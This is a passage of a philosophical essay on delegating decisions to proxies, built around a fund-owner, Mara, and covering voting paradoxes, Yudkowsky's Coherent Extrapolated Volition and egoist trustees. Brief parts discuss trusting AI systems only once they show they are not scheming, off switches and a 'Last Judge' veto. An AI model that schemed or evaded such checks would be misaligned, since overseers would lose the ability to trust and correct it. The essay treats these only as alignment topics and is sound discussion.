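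The proposal also depends on recognising good reflection. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans, designing tests of philosophical skill, and then asking systems that pass whether there are objective moral truths. This raises Mara's problem of recognising a moral expert. The comparison with chess makes the problem look too easy, because a beginner who doubts Carlsen's skill can test it by playing him, and there is no comparable test of moral expertise. The claim that AI systems are already nicer and more reflective than people rests mainly on their reasonable answers to difficult questions, which are weak evidence of what they would do with power.

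The essay recommends trusting AI systems only after they have shown that they aren't scheming, that their preferences change only for good reason, and that they can handle lower-stakes work such as running a company. An early handover should ideally be reversible. People could also keep the solar system to run as they please and let the AI systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

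Mara could make a similar deal with her trustee. She could put the 30 units for her old age under strict instructions, since his comfort can't substitute for hers, however wise he is. She could then let him use his own judgement with 10 of the other 70, see what he does, and release the rest gradually if she is impressed. For those 70 units, the quality of his thinking is a good reason to choose him over somebody who merely agrees with her today. She should still ask what he cared about before he started reflecting, because careful reflection may not lead everyone to the same values.

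## Groups as proxies

Mara could also leave her fund to a group, such as the board of a foundation. A single trustee already has preferences on many questions, but a group may have none until it adopts a procedure for combining its members' opinions. So if Mara appoints a group as an independent proxy, she is also choosing a procedure, whether she realises it or not.

### Finding out what a group wants

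Suppose the board has three members, who disagree about whether the fund should go to a hospice, a clinic or medical research.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Hospice | Clinic | Research |
| Ben | Clinic | Research | Hospice |
| Chloe | Research | Hospice | Clinic |

Ana and Chloe prefer the hospice to the clinic, Ana and Ben prefer the clinic to research, and Ben and Chloe prefer research to the hospice. So whichever option the board funds, there is another that two of its three members prefer. The French philosopher Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

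If the board votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins. If the members start with the hospice and the clinic, for example, the hospice wins and then loses to research. A secretary who sets the order of the votes can therefore decide where the money goes without having a vote. Each member has a sensible ranking, but there is no answer to what the board wants until the members settle the procedure.

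Cycles may be rare in practice. If each member is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or about 6%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles become more likely as the numbers of voters and options grow, but can be much less likely if opinions are less evenly spread. They can't happen if the options lie along a line and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. This might be true of how much to spend this year, but probably not of a choice between a hospice, a clinic and research.

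Procedures can also disagree when there is no cycle. Suppose 34 of a charity's 100 members rank the hospice first, then the clinic, then research. Another 33 rank the clinic first, research second and the hospice last, and the other 33 rank research first, the clinic second and the hospice last. If everyone votes for their favourite, the hospice wins, although 66 members rank it last. In head-to-head votes, the clinic beats the hospice by 66 to 34 and research by 67 to 33.

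The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure avoids every problem of this sort. With three or more options, no way of turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and has no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
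- No single member always gets their way.

A group can escape by giving up one of the conditions or by using more information than rankings, such as how strongly people feel.

Boards often have to agree on the reasons for a grant as well as the grant itself. Suppose Mara's board should fund a clinic if and only if the clinic treats people in severe pain and is honestly run.

| Member | Does it treat severe pain? | Is it honestly run? | Should the board fund it? |
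| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member applies the rule correctly, but the majority's three answers contradict it. The clinic gets the money if the board votes on the two reasons and draws the conclusion, but not if it votes directly on the grant. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this problem the *discursive dilemma*. In 2002 he and Christian List proved that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgements, treats all members equally, and decides every proposition in the same way, based only on members' judgements about that proposition.

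The dilemma affects faithful boards too. Even if Mara had written the rule about honest clinics herself, the board could still obey her by voting either on the reasons or on the grant, so she should specify which in advance.

### When a group judges better than a person

Condorcet also gave the best-known argument for trusting groups. Suppose eleven board members have to decide which of two hospitals relieves more pain for the money. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least six members are, and the probability of that is about 75%.

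According to *Condorcet's jury theorem*, a majority of an odd-sized group is more likely to be right than any one member if the members judge independently and each has the same probability of being right, above 50% but below 100%. The majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

| Members | Majority's accuracy if each is right 60% of the time | If each is right 50% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
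| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

A group would need 17 members who are each right 60% of the time to match one trustee who is right 80% of the time. The last column shows the danger of a large group whose members tend to be wrong, perhaps because they all assume that newer hospitals are better.

Independence is hard to achieve. If five of the eleven members copy the chair, those six are a majority, and the board is right only as often as the chair is. Members who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same report. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) write that real voters "notoriously" violate the independence premise. They start from premises they consider defensible and prove a more modest theorem, that large crowds do better than small groups but can still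 be wrong.

The most important premise for Mara is that everyone is answering the same question and that it has one right answer. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind these results. There is presumably a fact about which hospital relieves more pain. When the question is whether the hospice deserves the money more than research does, there is a right answer only if some standard settles it, such as a moral truth or what Mara would want on reflection. Without such a standard, the 75% isn't the probability of anything. And if each of the eleven board members votes for whatever would be best for themselves, they are each answering a different question.

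The case for majority voting is stronger when a group tries to choose as the person would than when its members use their own judgment, since there is often a right answer about what a particular person would want, even if there may be none about what anyone should want. If three relatives could each predict a patient's wishes 68% of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority of them would be right about 76% of the time. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because relatives often resemble each other and project their own wishes onto the patient, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

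One can also defend majority rule without assuming that there is a right answer. With two options, it leaves as few members as possible on the losing side. But if some members care more than others, it may not produce the most satisfaction overall. Suppose six members would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from one plan, and the other five would each gain 3 from another. The majority would choose a total gain of 6 over a total gain of 15. Giving votes in proportion to what each person has at stake would fix this. But Mara has little reason to care how satisfied the board members are, unless she is one of them or values their satisfaction.

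### Coherent extrapolated volition

The board members in these examples vote on their present opinions. By contrast, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that an extremely powerful AI should do what humanity would agree on if people knew more and thought better. The AI would be a faithful proxy for humanity as a whole. But for any one person who supports the plan, humanity works more like an independent proxy, because it may not want what she wants.

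"Volition" here means what someone would want after a certain kind of improvement, and "extrapolating" it means working out what that would be. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The AI corrects people's factual mistakes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew this, he would ask for box B.
2. It works out what they would conclude with more time or intelligence. Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana might find a much simpler one after another week of thought.
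3. It takes account of who they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred, which he thinks is never a good reason to kill. If he grew into the person he hopes to be, the thought would horrify him, so the AI doesn't count the killing as part of his volition.
4. It considers how people would develop in each other's company, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.
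5. It looks for agreement among the results and acts where it finds enough.

People's wishes about the process also count. If Fred wouldn't want a certain desire to influence the result, the AI should leave that desire out. The process can even replace itself if people would want that. Yudkowsky means it only as a starting point for finding out what arrangement humanity would choose.

Agreement depends on how strong and consistent people's preferences are, as well as on how many people hold them. Yudkowsky says that a weak and inconsistent preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and consistent one held by 10%. It should also take more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives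 with cheesecake today, but a fairly good reason to stop anybody from destroying all the cheesecakes. If people's extrapolated wishes are too chaotic to interpret, the AI should stop safely rather than guess.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, says that an AI should prevent outcomes nearly everyone would object to, such as being turned into paperclips, and not intervene where people might never agree, such as on pizza toppings. This is a sensible response to cycles, because a group with no overall ranking can still agree about some things. But the AI would need an exact rule for deciding when a strong minority outweighs a weak majority, and the 2004 proposal doesn't provide one. The restatement also says that the whole plan is far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at such an AI.

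### Why include everyone?

Yudkowsky argues from fairness that the programmers are ordinary people who don't deserve more influence than anybody else. He imagines someone called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for Dennis to own the world. Nobody but Dennis would advise the programmers to listen to him. If people had to give advice without mentioning their own names, they would find it hard to recommend anything so one-sided.

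Including everyone also gives people less reason to fight over the AI. Arbital compares this to two scientists disagreeing about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, and both would dislike a figure halfway between the two. But they could agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. Similarly, people who disagree about values might agree on a method before they know the result.

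One argument for inclusion is that it protects against one's own errors. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled and cautious enough to build such an AI, and who sincerely worry about getting its values wrong, and asks what he would advise them to do. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, because they would refuse, just as he would refuse if they told him to implement the Qur'an. But he could advise them not to trust their present opinions, to extrapolate what they would want if they knew more, and to include the rest of the world. He thinks they would give him the same advice, and he follows it because he might also be badly wrong without knowing it.

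These arguments don't all support giving everyone equal weight. A commenter on the restatement points out that people could argue for weighting by present influence, or for including everyone who has ever lived or everyone who might live in future. And if the aim is to avoid conflict, it might be best to give each person just enough influence to stop them from fighting. Equal weights would take a lot of influence away from investors, regulators and researchers, who are particularly able to cause trouble. So avoiding conflict may mean giving powerful people more than the equal share that fairness favours.

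It is also hard to say who counts as "everyone." Arbital would include all living humans but not other mammals. It argues that people's extrapolated wishes will protect animals if people would come to care about them on reflection, and that extrapolated animals might want terrible things. But it admits that similar arguments could justify including only the people who built the AI, since they could also come to care about everyone else. Its remaining reason for leaving out animals is that they can't support the project or object to being excluded.

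Young children and uncontacted tribes can't do so either, yet Arbital includes them, partly because ignoring powerless living people seems unfair and partly because they will have to live in the resulting future. These are good reasons, but they apply to many animals too. A boundary around living humans may be the easiest for people to agree on, but it isn't necessarily the fairest.

### Why not choose the best people?

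Someone who trusts humanity less might prefer to extrapolate only a selected group. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a blog post about Yudkowsky's proposal, suggests using Nobel Prize winners, though probably not Peace Prize winners. It concedes that including everyone is the more obvious choice for people to agree on, but argues that a small group would be more practical. Scanning billions of brains might be impossible or require overriding people who refuse. Prizewinners might also be more decent than average, have more refined tastes, and agree with each other more often, which would make it easier for the AI to reach a clear result.

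One commenter replies that Nobel Prize winners differ from other people mainly in being cleverer, and that the process is already based on what people would want if they were cleverer. There is little reason to think that doing great science makes someone kind. The jury theorem suggests another problem. A group chosen because its members think alike will give a clearer answer, but its members are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

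Yudkowsky objects to weighting people by wisdom mainly because somebody has to define wisdom. If the programmers do it, he says, they are taking over the world by proxy. And if even the wisest people aren't wise enough as they are, the AI will have to extrapolate them too, so it might as well extrapolate everybody.

The blog post maintains its position despite the comparison with al-Qaeda. Its author would want al-Qaeda to include all of humanity rather than a panel of its own choosing, but also thinks that Nobel Prize winners would do better than humanity. These views are consistent, but they give up the insurance of including everyone, because people with bad values would also judge their own panel to be the exception.

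These arguments matter much less for a private fund. Mara can't appoint anyone to rule over other people, but the 100 units are her own, and strangers have no obvious right to an equal say in how she spends them. She may entrust the fund to a board of people she considers wise. She should still remember that she could be wrong about them, and perhaps include someone whom people with different values would also trust.

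### When the group wants something terrible

Extrapolation might not make people kind. Yudkowsky worries that only 20% of humanity might end up caring about fairness. The other 80% could then allow anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them. The majority would lose nothing under this rule, and the victims wouldn't have a vote because they wouldn't exist yet.

He thinks the programmers shouldn't correct the result themselves, because that would amount to taking over the world. But they may refuse to run the AI. As he puts it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They could also appoint a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

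Arbital describes a more elaborate check, in which the AI first extrapolates everyone's volition and then asks whether the project's contributors, as extrapolated, would find the result acceptable. If they wouldn't, it tries again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This is less of a power grab than letting the contributors decide the outcome, but it protects only the victims they would care about.

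Another complaint is that a group may do terrible things to one of its members. In an exchange in Yudkowsky's paper, a libertarian questioner objects to a system that could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky replies that the extrapolated majority could later choose to give everyone a separate sphere. But he says that if the programmers began with separate spheres, there might be no way to change the rules governing them. He also doubts he could write a good bill of rights, and guesses that at least three of any ten rights he listed would be wrong.

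He adds that purely individual extrapolation could be bad for people who can't yet want what is good for them. A six-month-old baby has no plan to become an adult. An AI that followed only the baby's volition might turn the baby into some sort of super-infant, which most parents would consider a disaster.

Yudkowsky may be right about the baby, but an adult can want protection from what others want for her. Suppose a large majority sincerely want to punish her for her beliefs. She could be given a strong say over decisions specifically about her. Since she could later give it up, the rules wouldn't be permanent in quite the way Yudkowsky fears, although one person who refused could still block a change that would help everybody else.

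Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even a small protected sphere can conflict with unanimous preferences. Suppose Prue disapproves of a racy novel that Lou likes. She would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than let Lou enjoy it. Lou would most like Prue to read it, and would next prefer to read it himself. If each controls their own reading, the group must rank Lou reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prue reading it. But both prefer Prue reading it to Lou reading it, so the result is another cycle. To protect people's private choices, a group may have to ignore some of their preferences about each other's choices, even unanimous ones.

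It also matters what happens if the members can't agree. Arbital discusses a system in which representatives of different views bargain, and a random person becomes dictator if the talks fail. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives enormous power to anyone who truly wants to hurt others. Suppose the best future is worth 1 to most people, an empty future is worth 0, and a hell is worth −100. If 1% of people want to create that hell for everyone else, a random dictator gives the others an expected value of at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% everything in return for being left alone. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason to reject a random dictator as the fallback.

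### Leaving room for later generations

A group that includes every living person still leaves out people who come later. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that nobody should permanently impose present values on the future, whether those values are a company's, a country's or everyone's. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their moral views 2,000 years ago.

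Soares thinks a small group may have to act to prevent a catastrophe from AI, because no competent worldwide body exists to do it. That group should first remove the immediate danger. It would then have no reason to rush, and should pass decisions about the long-term future to a process that allows people's values to improve.

Soares guesses that it would make little or no difference whether an AI extrapolated his own volition or humanity's, since his reflective self would probably choose to consult humanity anyway. If most people were like this, it would hardly matter whom the AI extrapolated. But Soares already cares about fairness and moral progress, whereas Dennis might still want to own the world after thinking for a thousand years.

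A commenter objects that no procedure is neutral, because there are many ways to let values develop, most of them bad, and anyone who picks a good one is relying on their own values. The commenter thinks this is fine, as long as people admit it. This seems right, but some procedures impose much less of the chooser's values than others. If Mara's charter requires the board to fund one particular hospice forever, she controls far more of the future than if it requires the board to reduce suffering and lets later members decide how.

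She could make some parts of the charter harder to change than others. The board of eleven could choose grants by simple majority but might need nine votes to change the fund's purpose. The higher threshold favors her present values, so she should use it only for those she would be sorriest to see the board abandon. Even those values could be mistaken, as a Roman with a similar fund might have protected the gladiatorial games.

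### Choosing a group

Mara should first look for members who are likely to be right about the questions they will face and who learn about them from different sources. A doctor, a former patient and an accountant may make a better board than three eminent doctors who trained together. She should also find out who appoints new members, because a board that fills its own vacancies may gradually replace a varied group with people who all agree.

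She should then try the procedure on a difficult case, such as the three-way disagreement between Ana, Ben and Chloe. She should check who decides the order of the votes, and whether the money stays in the bank if nobody can agree. Leaving it there gives a lot of power to any member who doesn't mind if patients wait, even though it may sound cautious.

A fair procedure can still treat a minority badly, and Mara may be the minority. All eleven members could vote, for excellent reasons, to spend the 30 units meant for her old age on the hospice. She could protect that money by keeping it out of the fund. Patients may also need protection, such as a rule that no majority can approve experiments on them without their consent.

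Finally, Mara has to decide whether to join the board herself. If the other ten members are each equally likely to vote either way on a grant, they will split evenly about 25% of the time, and her vote will decide the outcome. On a board of 101, this falls to about 8%. If each of the others has a 60% chance of favouring the same side, her vote will decide the outcome about 20% of the time on the small board and 1% on the large one.

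Joining the board would also let her explain what she wants and notice when the board begins to depart from it. But the others may be reluctant to disagree with her because it is her money. If five of them always vote as she does, she is still making every decision herself.

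## The objection that egoism may be objectively correct

Most of the advice so far treats wisdom in a trustee as a good thing. Mara looks for someone who gets his facts right and changes his mind for good reasons, then lets him decide how to use the 70 units she wants to spend on relieving suffering. But if egoism is true, someone who reasons that well may discover that it is. He would then conclude that he ought to spend the money on himself, and Mara would have done better with somebody less thoughtful.

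### How the objection works

The argument below doesn't come from any particular philosopher, but it combines familiar claims about egoism.

1. Each person ought to pursue their own good, and nothing else for its own sake.
2. A wise enough proxy would realise this.
3. A proxy who realised it would act on it.
4. The proxy's good is separate from the delegator's, and serving the delegator isn't the best way for the proxy to pursue it.
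5. So a wise enough proxy would neglect the delegator's good.

This problem does not arise if the correct view is agent-neutral. For example, if everyone ought to reduce suffering, a trustee who discovers this also learns what Mara ought to do with her money, whereas a trustee who discovers that egoism is correct learns only what he himself ought to do with it.

Some invented numbers show how differently wisdom affects the outcome in the two cases. Suppose that everyone ought to reduce suffering, and that the trustee spends all 100 units well if he works this out but only 50 if he doesn't. Now suppose that egoism is correct. If the trustee works this out, he keeps all 100 units. If he doesn't, he still believes that trustees should look after their clients, and spends 80 units on things that benefit Mara.

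| Chance that the trustee finds the correct view | Average units well spent if everyone ought to reduce suffering | Average units spent on Mara's good if egoism is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50 | 80 |
| 50% | 75 | 40 |
| 90% | 95 | 8 |

The table assumes that an egoist has nothing to gain from being honest, which is often false. A wiser egoist may also be better at seeing when honesty would benefit them. So if egoism is correct, a wiser proxy may serve Mara worse, but not necessarily.

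The same difference affects what Mara should write in her instructions. If she tells the trustee to "do whatever is right", she might mean what would be right for her to do or what is right for him to do. Under an agent-neutral view, he would spend the money the same way on either reading. Under egoism, he would spend it on a comfortable old age for her if she meant the first, and on a boat for himself if she meant the second.

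### By whose standard does delegation fail?

Mara's present values favour spending 70 units on relieving suffering and 30 on her old age. But if egoism is correct, and giving money away does nothing for her own welfare, she ought to spend all 100 on herself.

| What happens to the fund | By Mara's present values | By her own good, as egoism requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mara spends 70 units on relieving suffering and 30 on herself | As it should be | 70 units lost |
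| Mara spends everything on herself | 70 units misspent | As it should be |
| A faithful trustee follows her instructions for a fee of 2 units | Only the fee lost | Slightly more than 70 units lost |
| An independent trustee who is an egoist spends everything on himself | Everything lost | Everything lost |
| An independent trustee who is an altruist spends everything on relieving suffering | 30 units misspent | Everything lost |

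Appointing an egoist as an independent proxy is disastrous by either standard. But if the standard is Mara's own good, she also does badly when she keeps the fund and spends it as she likes. Most of the loss by that standard comes from her values, so it isn't an objection to delegation in particular.

If her present values are the standard, the truth of egoism matters only indirectly, because it might make wise people more likely to believe it. A trustee who accepted egoism because of a bad argument and acted on it would serve her values just as badly as one who accepted it for good reasons.

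The objection also affects independent and faithful proxies differently. An independent trustee who becomes an egoist has the wrong aim, and he breaks no instruction by keeping the money, because Mara left him free to choose his aim. A faithful trustee's job still gives him the right aim, but he lacks a motive to pursue it, because he no longer sees Mara's wishes as a reason to act unless following them benefits him. This is a much more ordinary problem. People hire dentists and plumbers without asking whether they care about teeth or pipes, and an egoist who wanted a comfortable old age might sensibly hire someone to manage her savings.

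### Is egoism coherent?

The objection depends on *universal* egoism, the view that each person ought to look after their own interests. In 1957, the philosopher Brian Medlin contrasted this with *individual* egoism, the egotist's view that everybody should look after one particular person. A wise trustee would serve Mara if she were that person, and if the trustee were that person, Mara ought to give him the fund anyway. But it is hard to imagine what could make either of them so special, so individual egoism isn't a serious threat to delegation.

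G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that universal egoism contradicts itself. Shaver (2022), in *The Decline of Egoism*, sets out the argument in four steps, which go like this when the trustee is the egoist:

1. The trustee ought to maximise his own good.
2. Mara ought not to maximise the trustee's good, since she ought to maximise hers.
3. To call something the trustee's good is to say that it is good for the world that he has it.
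4. If it is good that he has it, everyone ought to help him have it, including Mara.

If this were right, universal egoism would be impossible, and a trustee who saw value in his own comfort would have to see the same value in Mara's. But an egoist can avoid the contradiction by talking about happiness instead of "my good", because "he ought to pursue his happiness" doesn't imply that Mara ought to pursue his happiness too.

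In another reply, from 1930, C. D. Broad pointed out that an egoist can accept that equally pleasant experiences are equally good, whoever has them, but deny that everyone should be concerned with all of them. On this view, each person should be concerned only with their own. Many people who aren't egoists also deny that one must always produce the most good. They think they should keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good, or help their own father before a stranger.

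Broad's reply seems right. A trustee could sincerely agree that Mara's comfort is just as valuable as his own and still see no reason to provide it. So if she interviews candidates, she shouldn't be reassured when they say that everybody's happiness is equally important.

One version of Moore's idea is stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone in pain seems to have reason to relieve it because of how it feels, not because it is his. If so, he has the same reason to relieve other people's pain. This would help Mara a lot, because she mostly cares about pain. But an egoist can insist that a pain gives a reason only to the person who feels it, so the argument makes egoism less plausible without showing that it is inconsistent.

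Another charge is that egoism makes incompatible recommendations. If two people would each benefit from the last seat at a hockey game, then under egoism each ought to take it, but they can't both succeed. Mara ought to keep her 100 units, and the trustee ought to get them from her if he can. But egoism includes no claim about which outcome is best overall. And a chess player can believe that her opponent ought to attack while hoping that he doesn't.

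The philosopher Kurt Baier thought a morality had to do better than this, because its purpose is to settle such conflicts. According to lecture notes from SIUE, this requires that an action that is right for the person doing it also be right for the person on the receiving end. A trustee who pockets the fund can't meet that requirement, but he can say he is making a claim only about what he has most reason to do, not about morality. He would keep the money either way, so Mara gains little by winning the argument over whether his view counts as a morality.

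Hauptli (2013), in *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"*, explains that Medlin thought ultimate moral principles express attitudes rather than state facts. On this view, someone who announces that everyone should look after themselves expresses a wish that Tom come out on top and that Dick come out on top, along with indifference to both. Medlin called this combination inconsistent, though not contradictory, and thought it couldn't guide anybody's conduct. John Hospers replied in 1961 that the egoist could hope only that each person *tries* to come out on top, like a spectator who enjoys a hard-fought game.

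Medlin's argument doesn't really address the objection that egoism may be true, because it starts from the premise that ultimate principles can't be true or false. If that premise is correct, it answers the objection without the rest of his argument, and if it is wrong, his argument rests on a false premise.

He also asked why an egoist would recommend egoism to other people, since an egoist normally benefits from their generosity. This does apply to proxies, because if Mara were an egoist, she would be foolish to convert her trustee to egoism. But a claim can be true and still be bad for people to learn, so this is a reason for egoists to keep quiet rather than evidence that they are wrong.

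### Is egoism plausible?

Egoism could be coherent and still be false. Shaver thinks the best argument against it is what he calls the grounds objection. H. A. Prichard, W. D. Ross and others developed this objection, and A. C. Ewing stated it most clearly. Egoism implies that the only reason not to hurt someone is that doing so would be bad for oneself. Ewing thought we can see that needlessly hurting another person is wrong whether or not it harms the person who does it. He suggested that egoism is tempting because self-interest is a reason and philosophers like to explain everything with one principle.

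Mara's trustee promised to spend the money as she asked. If egoism is correct, the promise itself gives him no reason to do so. Only the consequences for him count, such as a lawsuit. Most people would say that the promise is a reason, even if they think he could sometimes have a stronger reason to break it. This objection to egoism doesn't depend on egoism recommending something awful in a particular case, so an egoist can't answer it by showing that honesty is usually in the trustee's interest.

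The obvious reply is that this begs the question, since an egoist won't accept that a promise is a reason in itself. Alison Hills, the critic of moral deference, argues that people who believe in morality can keep believing in it anyway. Equally capable people who disagree about a matter of fact should both suspend judgement, but she thinks this doesn't apply to people whose main aim is to reach moral conclusions on their own. Mara can't comfortably use this defence. If she puts the trustee in charge because he is right more often than she is, she evidently cares more about the right answer than about working it out herself. His becoming an egoist would then be some evidence for egoism, though fairly weak evidence because he also stands to gain 100 units.

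Egoists also have to explain why one person should matter so much. Someone who thought she should promote only the welfare of blue-eyed people would need to give a reason. An egoist might say that his preference for his own welfare justifies promoting it, but a preference for blue-eyed people wouldn't justify favouring them. This defence is especially weak for Mara. Her strongest preference is about strangers, so if preferences were what mattered, she should give the money away.

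The most famous defence of egoism comes from Henry Sidgwick. He thought the distinction between one individual and another was "real and fundamental", and that he was concerned with the quality of his own existence in a way he wasn't with anybody else's. He couldn't see how to prove that this distinction shouldn't determine what a person ultimately aims at. A utilitarian also accepts that Mara and the trustee are different people, but doesn't conclude that each should care only about themselves.

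Sidgwick also found the opposite view compelling. In *Utilitarianism and Egoism in Sidgwickian Ethics*, Shaver quotes two of Sidgwick's principles: that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe, and that a rational being should aim at good generally. Sidgwick never found a way to refute either view. David Phillips thinks Sidgwick's argument for egoism succeeds better than his argument for utilitarianism, but Shaver disagrees.

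If Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason is correct, there are equally fundamental reasons to be moral and to serve oneself. A wise trustee would see a reason to relieve suffering and another to buy the boat, with nothing to decide between them. He could reasonably do either, so Mara should choose someone who likes helping people. On a harsher mixed view, which Shaver calls veto egoism, there can be moral reasons, but it is never rational to do something that isn't best for oneself. A trustee who held this view would be no safer than a pure egoist whenever stealing was better for him.

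More recently, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have suggested that evolution would have led our ancestors to find egoism convincing whether or not it was true, so its appeal is poor evidence for it. They think this doesn't apply to utilitarianism, since believing in it wouldn't have helped anyone leave more descendants. But evolution seems more likely to favour devotion to one's children and relatives than devotion to oneself. Rational egoism would sometimes require a parent to let her family die, which would make her genes less likely to be passed on. This may be why so few people believe in egoism, while the idea that we owe more to our families is extremely common.

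### What is good for the trustee?

Suppose the trustee believes that each person ought to pursue their own good, but his desire for less suffering in the world is stronger than his desire for a boat. If his good consists in getting what he wants, he may serve it by spending the fund on patients. The objection's assumption that his good is separate from what Mara wants would then be false.

Many philosophers think such a view of welfare makes self-sacrifice impossible. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) discusses a case from Mark Overvold about a father who wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons all graduate and have happy lives. Had he lived, he would have had a long and mostly satisfying life, with occasional guilt. He knew all this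 and preferred to die. If the best life for him is whichever one he prefers when fully informed, he sacrificed nothing, which is absurd.

Heathwood thinks we should compare lives by the desires the person has during each one, counting how many are satisfied or frustrated and how strong they are. He thinks it is a mistake to rank whole lives by what the person prefers at the moment of choosing. All desires count, including those about other people. The father's long life would have contained far more satisfied desires than the short one, so he did make a sacrifice, even though he wanted to.

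This distinction matters for an altruistic trustee who could either be honest or steal the fund. Suppose that if he is honest, he satisfies desires worth 60 and frustrates desires worth 10, for a balance of 50. If he steals, he frustrates desires worth 40 because he feels terrible for two years. But he then gets used to being rich, wants what rich people want, and satisfies desires worth 120, for a balance of 80. Today he prefers the honest life. On the theory Overvold attacks, this preference makes the honest life better for him, so egoism requires him to be honest. On Heathwood's theory, the thief's life is better for him, so egoism requires him to steal, even though he would hate to.

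| What is good for the trustee | What he ought to do if egoism is correct |
| --- | --- |
| The life he prefers when fully informed | Spend the fund on patients |
| The life with the best balance of satisfied desires | Steal the fund, given the scores above |
| Getting what he wants for himself | Steal the fund, unless he would probably be caught |
| Acting virtuously | Do as he promised |

The last row is the ancient form of egoism that Kraut describes in *Egoism and altruism* (1998). On this view, a person's good consists largely or entirely in acting virtuously. A trustee who accepted it would be very safe to employ. But it seems wrong to tell someone who cares nothing for strangers, and has no false beliefs, that helping them would make him better off. He might have a duty to help them even if he wouldn't benefit. Ewing also complained that a man who chose every action for its effect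 on his own character would be more of a prig than a saint.

The theory of welfare also affects how badly Mara is doing. If her good is whatever she would prefer when fully informed, and she would still prefer to spend 70 units on strangers, then her gifts are consistent with egoism. A faithful proxy who followed her reflective preferences would serve both her values and her good. But this result depends on making egoism so broad that it hardly conflicts with altruism. On theories of welfare that make egoism a distinctive view, it does threaten her plans.

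The boundary between one person's good and another's may be less sharp than egoists assume. Parfit imagined a surgeon moving each half of someone's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with her memories and goals. Neither can be identical to her, since they aren't identical to each other, but it seems reasonable for her to care about both as she cares about her own future. If psychological connection rather than identity justifies this special concern, a modified egoism might give such people reason to look after each other. No such trustees exist yet, and for ordinary ones the idea mostly shows that egoists have to explain why a person should care so much about the person she will be in forty years, who will share few of her memories or goals.

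### Why an egoist might be loyal

Someone who believed that egoism was correct wouldn't necessarily try to benefit himself on every occasion. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in the desert at midnight. A stranger could drive him home, and he offers to pay her when they arrive. But he never does anything that he believes will be worse for him, he is a hopeless liar, and once he is home he will have no selfish reason to pay. She can tell that he won't pay, so she drives off without him. It would have been better for him to be someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

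If egoism is correct, people may have reason to acquire dispositions, or even beliefs, that aren't egoistic. Parfit didn't think this refuted the self-interest theory, since people would be following the theory in making the change. But it weakens the objection's claim that a proxy who recognised the truth of egoism would act on it. For example, a wise trustee might have decided years ago to become honest because honest people get hired and have friends.

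Philosophers disagree about whether it would be rational for the trustee to keep his promise when the time came. Parfit thought it could be rational to become someone who would then act irrationally. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition to keep agreements, it is also rational to act on it. Mara doesn't mind which of them is right as long as the trustee keeps his promise, although he might be more likely to stop keeping it if he thinks he is being irrational.

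The argument requires people to be able to recognise honesty. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not perfectly. Suppose an honest trustee earns a fee of 10 units from each client, while a dishonest one can take 100. The honest trustee earns more only if clients are more than ten times as likely to hire an honest candidate as a dishonest one. This requires very good judgement, since clients who hire 80% of the honest candidates would have to hire fewer than 8% of the dishonest ones.

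The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly doubts that egoists need to become sincerely moral. They can get most of the benefits by behaving well long enough to be trusted, since other people often can't see their motives and may not care about them. Sincere conversion is also risky because it might commit them to a sacrifice that nothing could make up for. An egoist who behaves impeccably until Mara gives him the whole fund would avoid that risk.

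### Contracts

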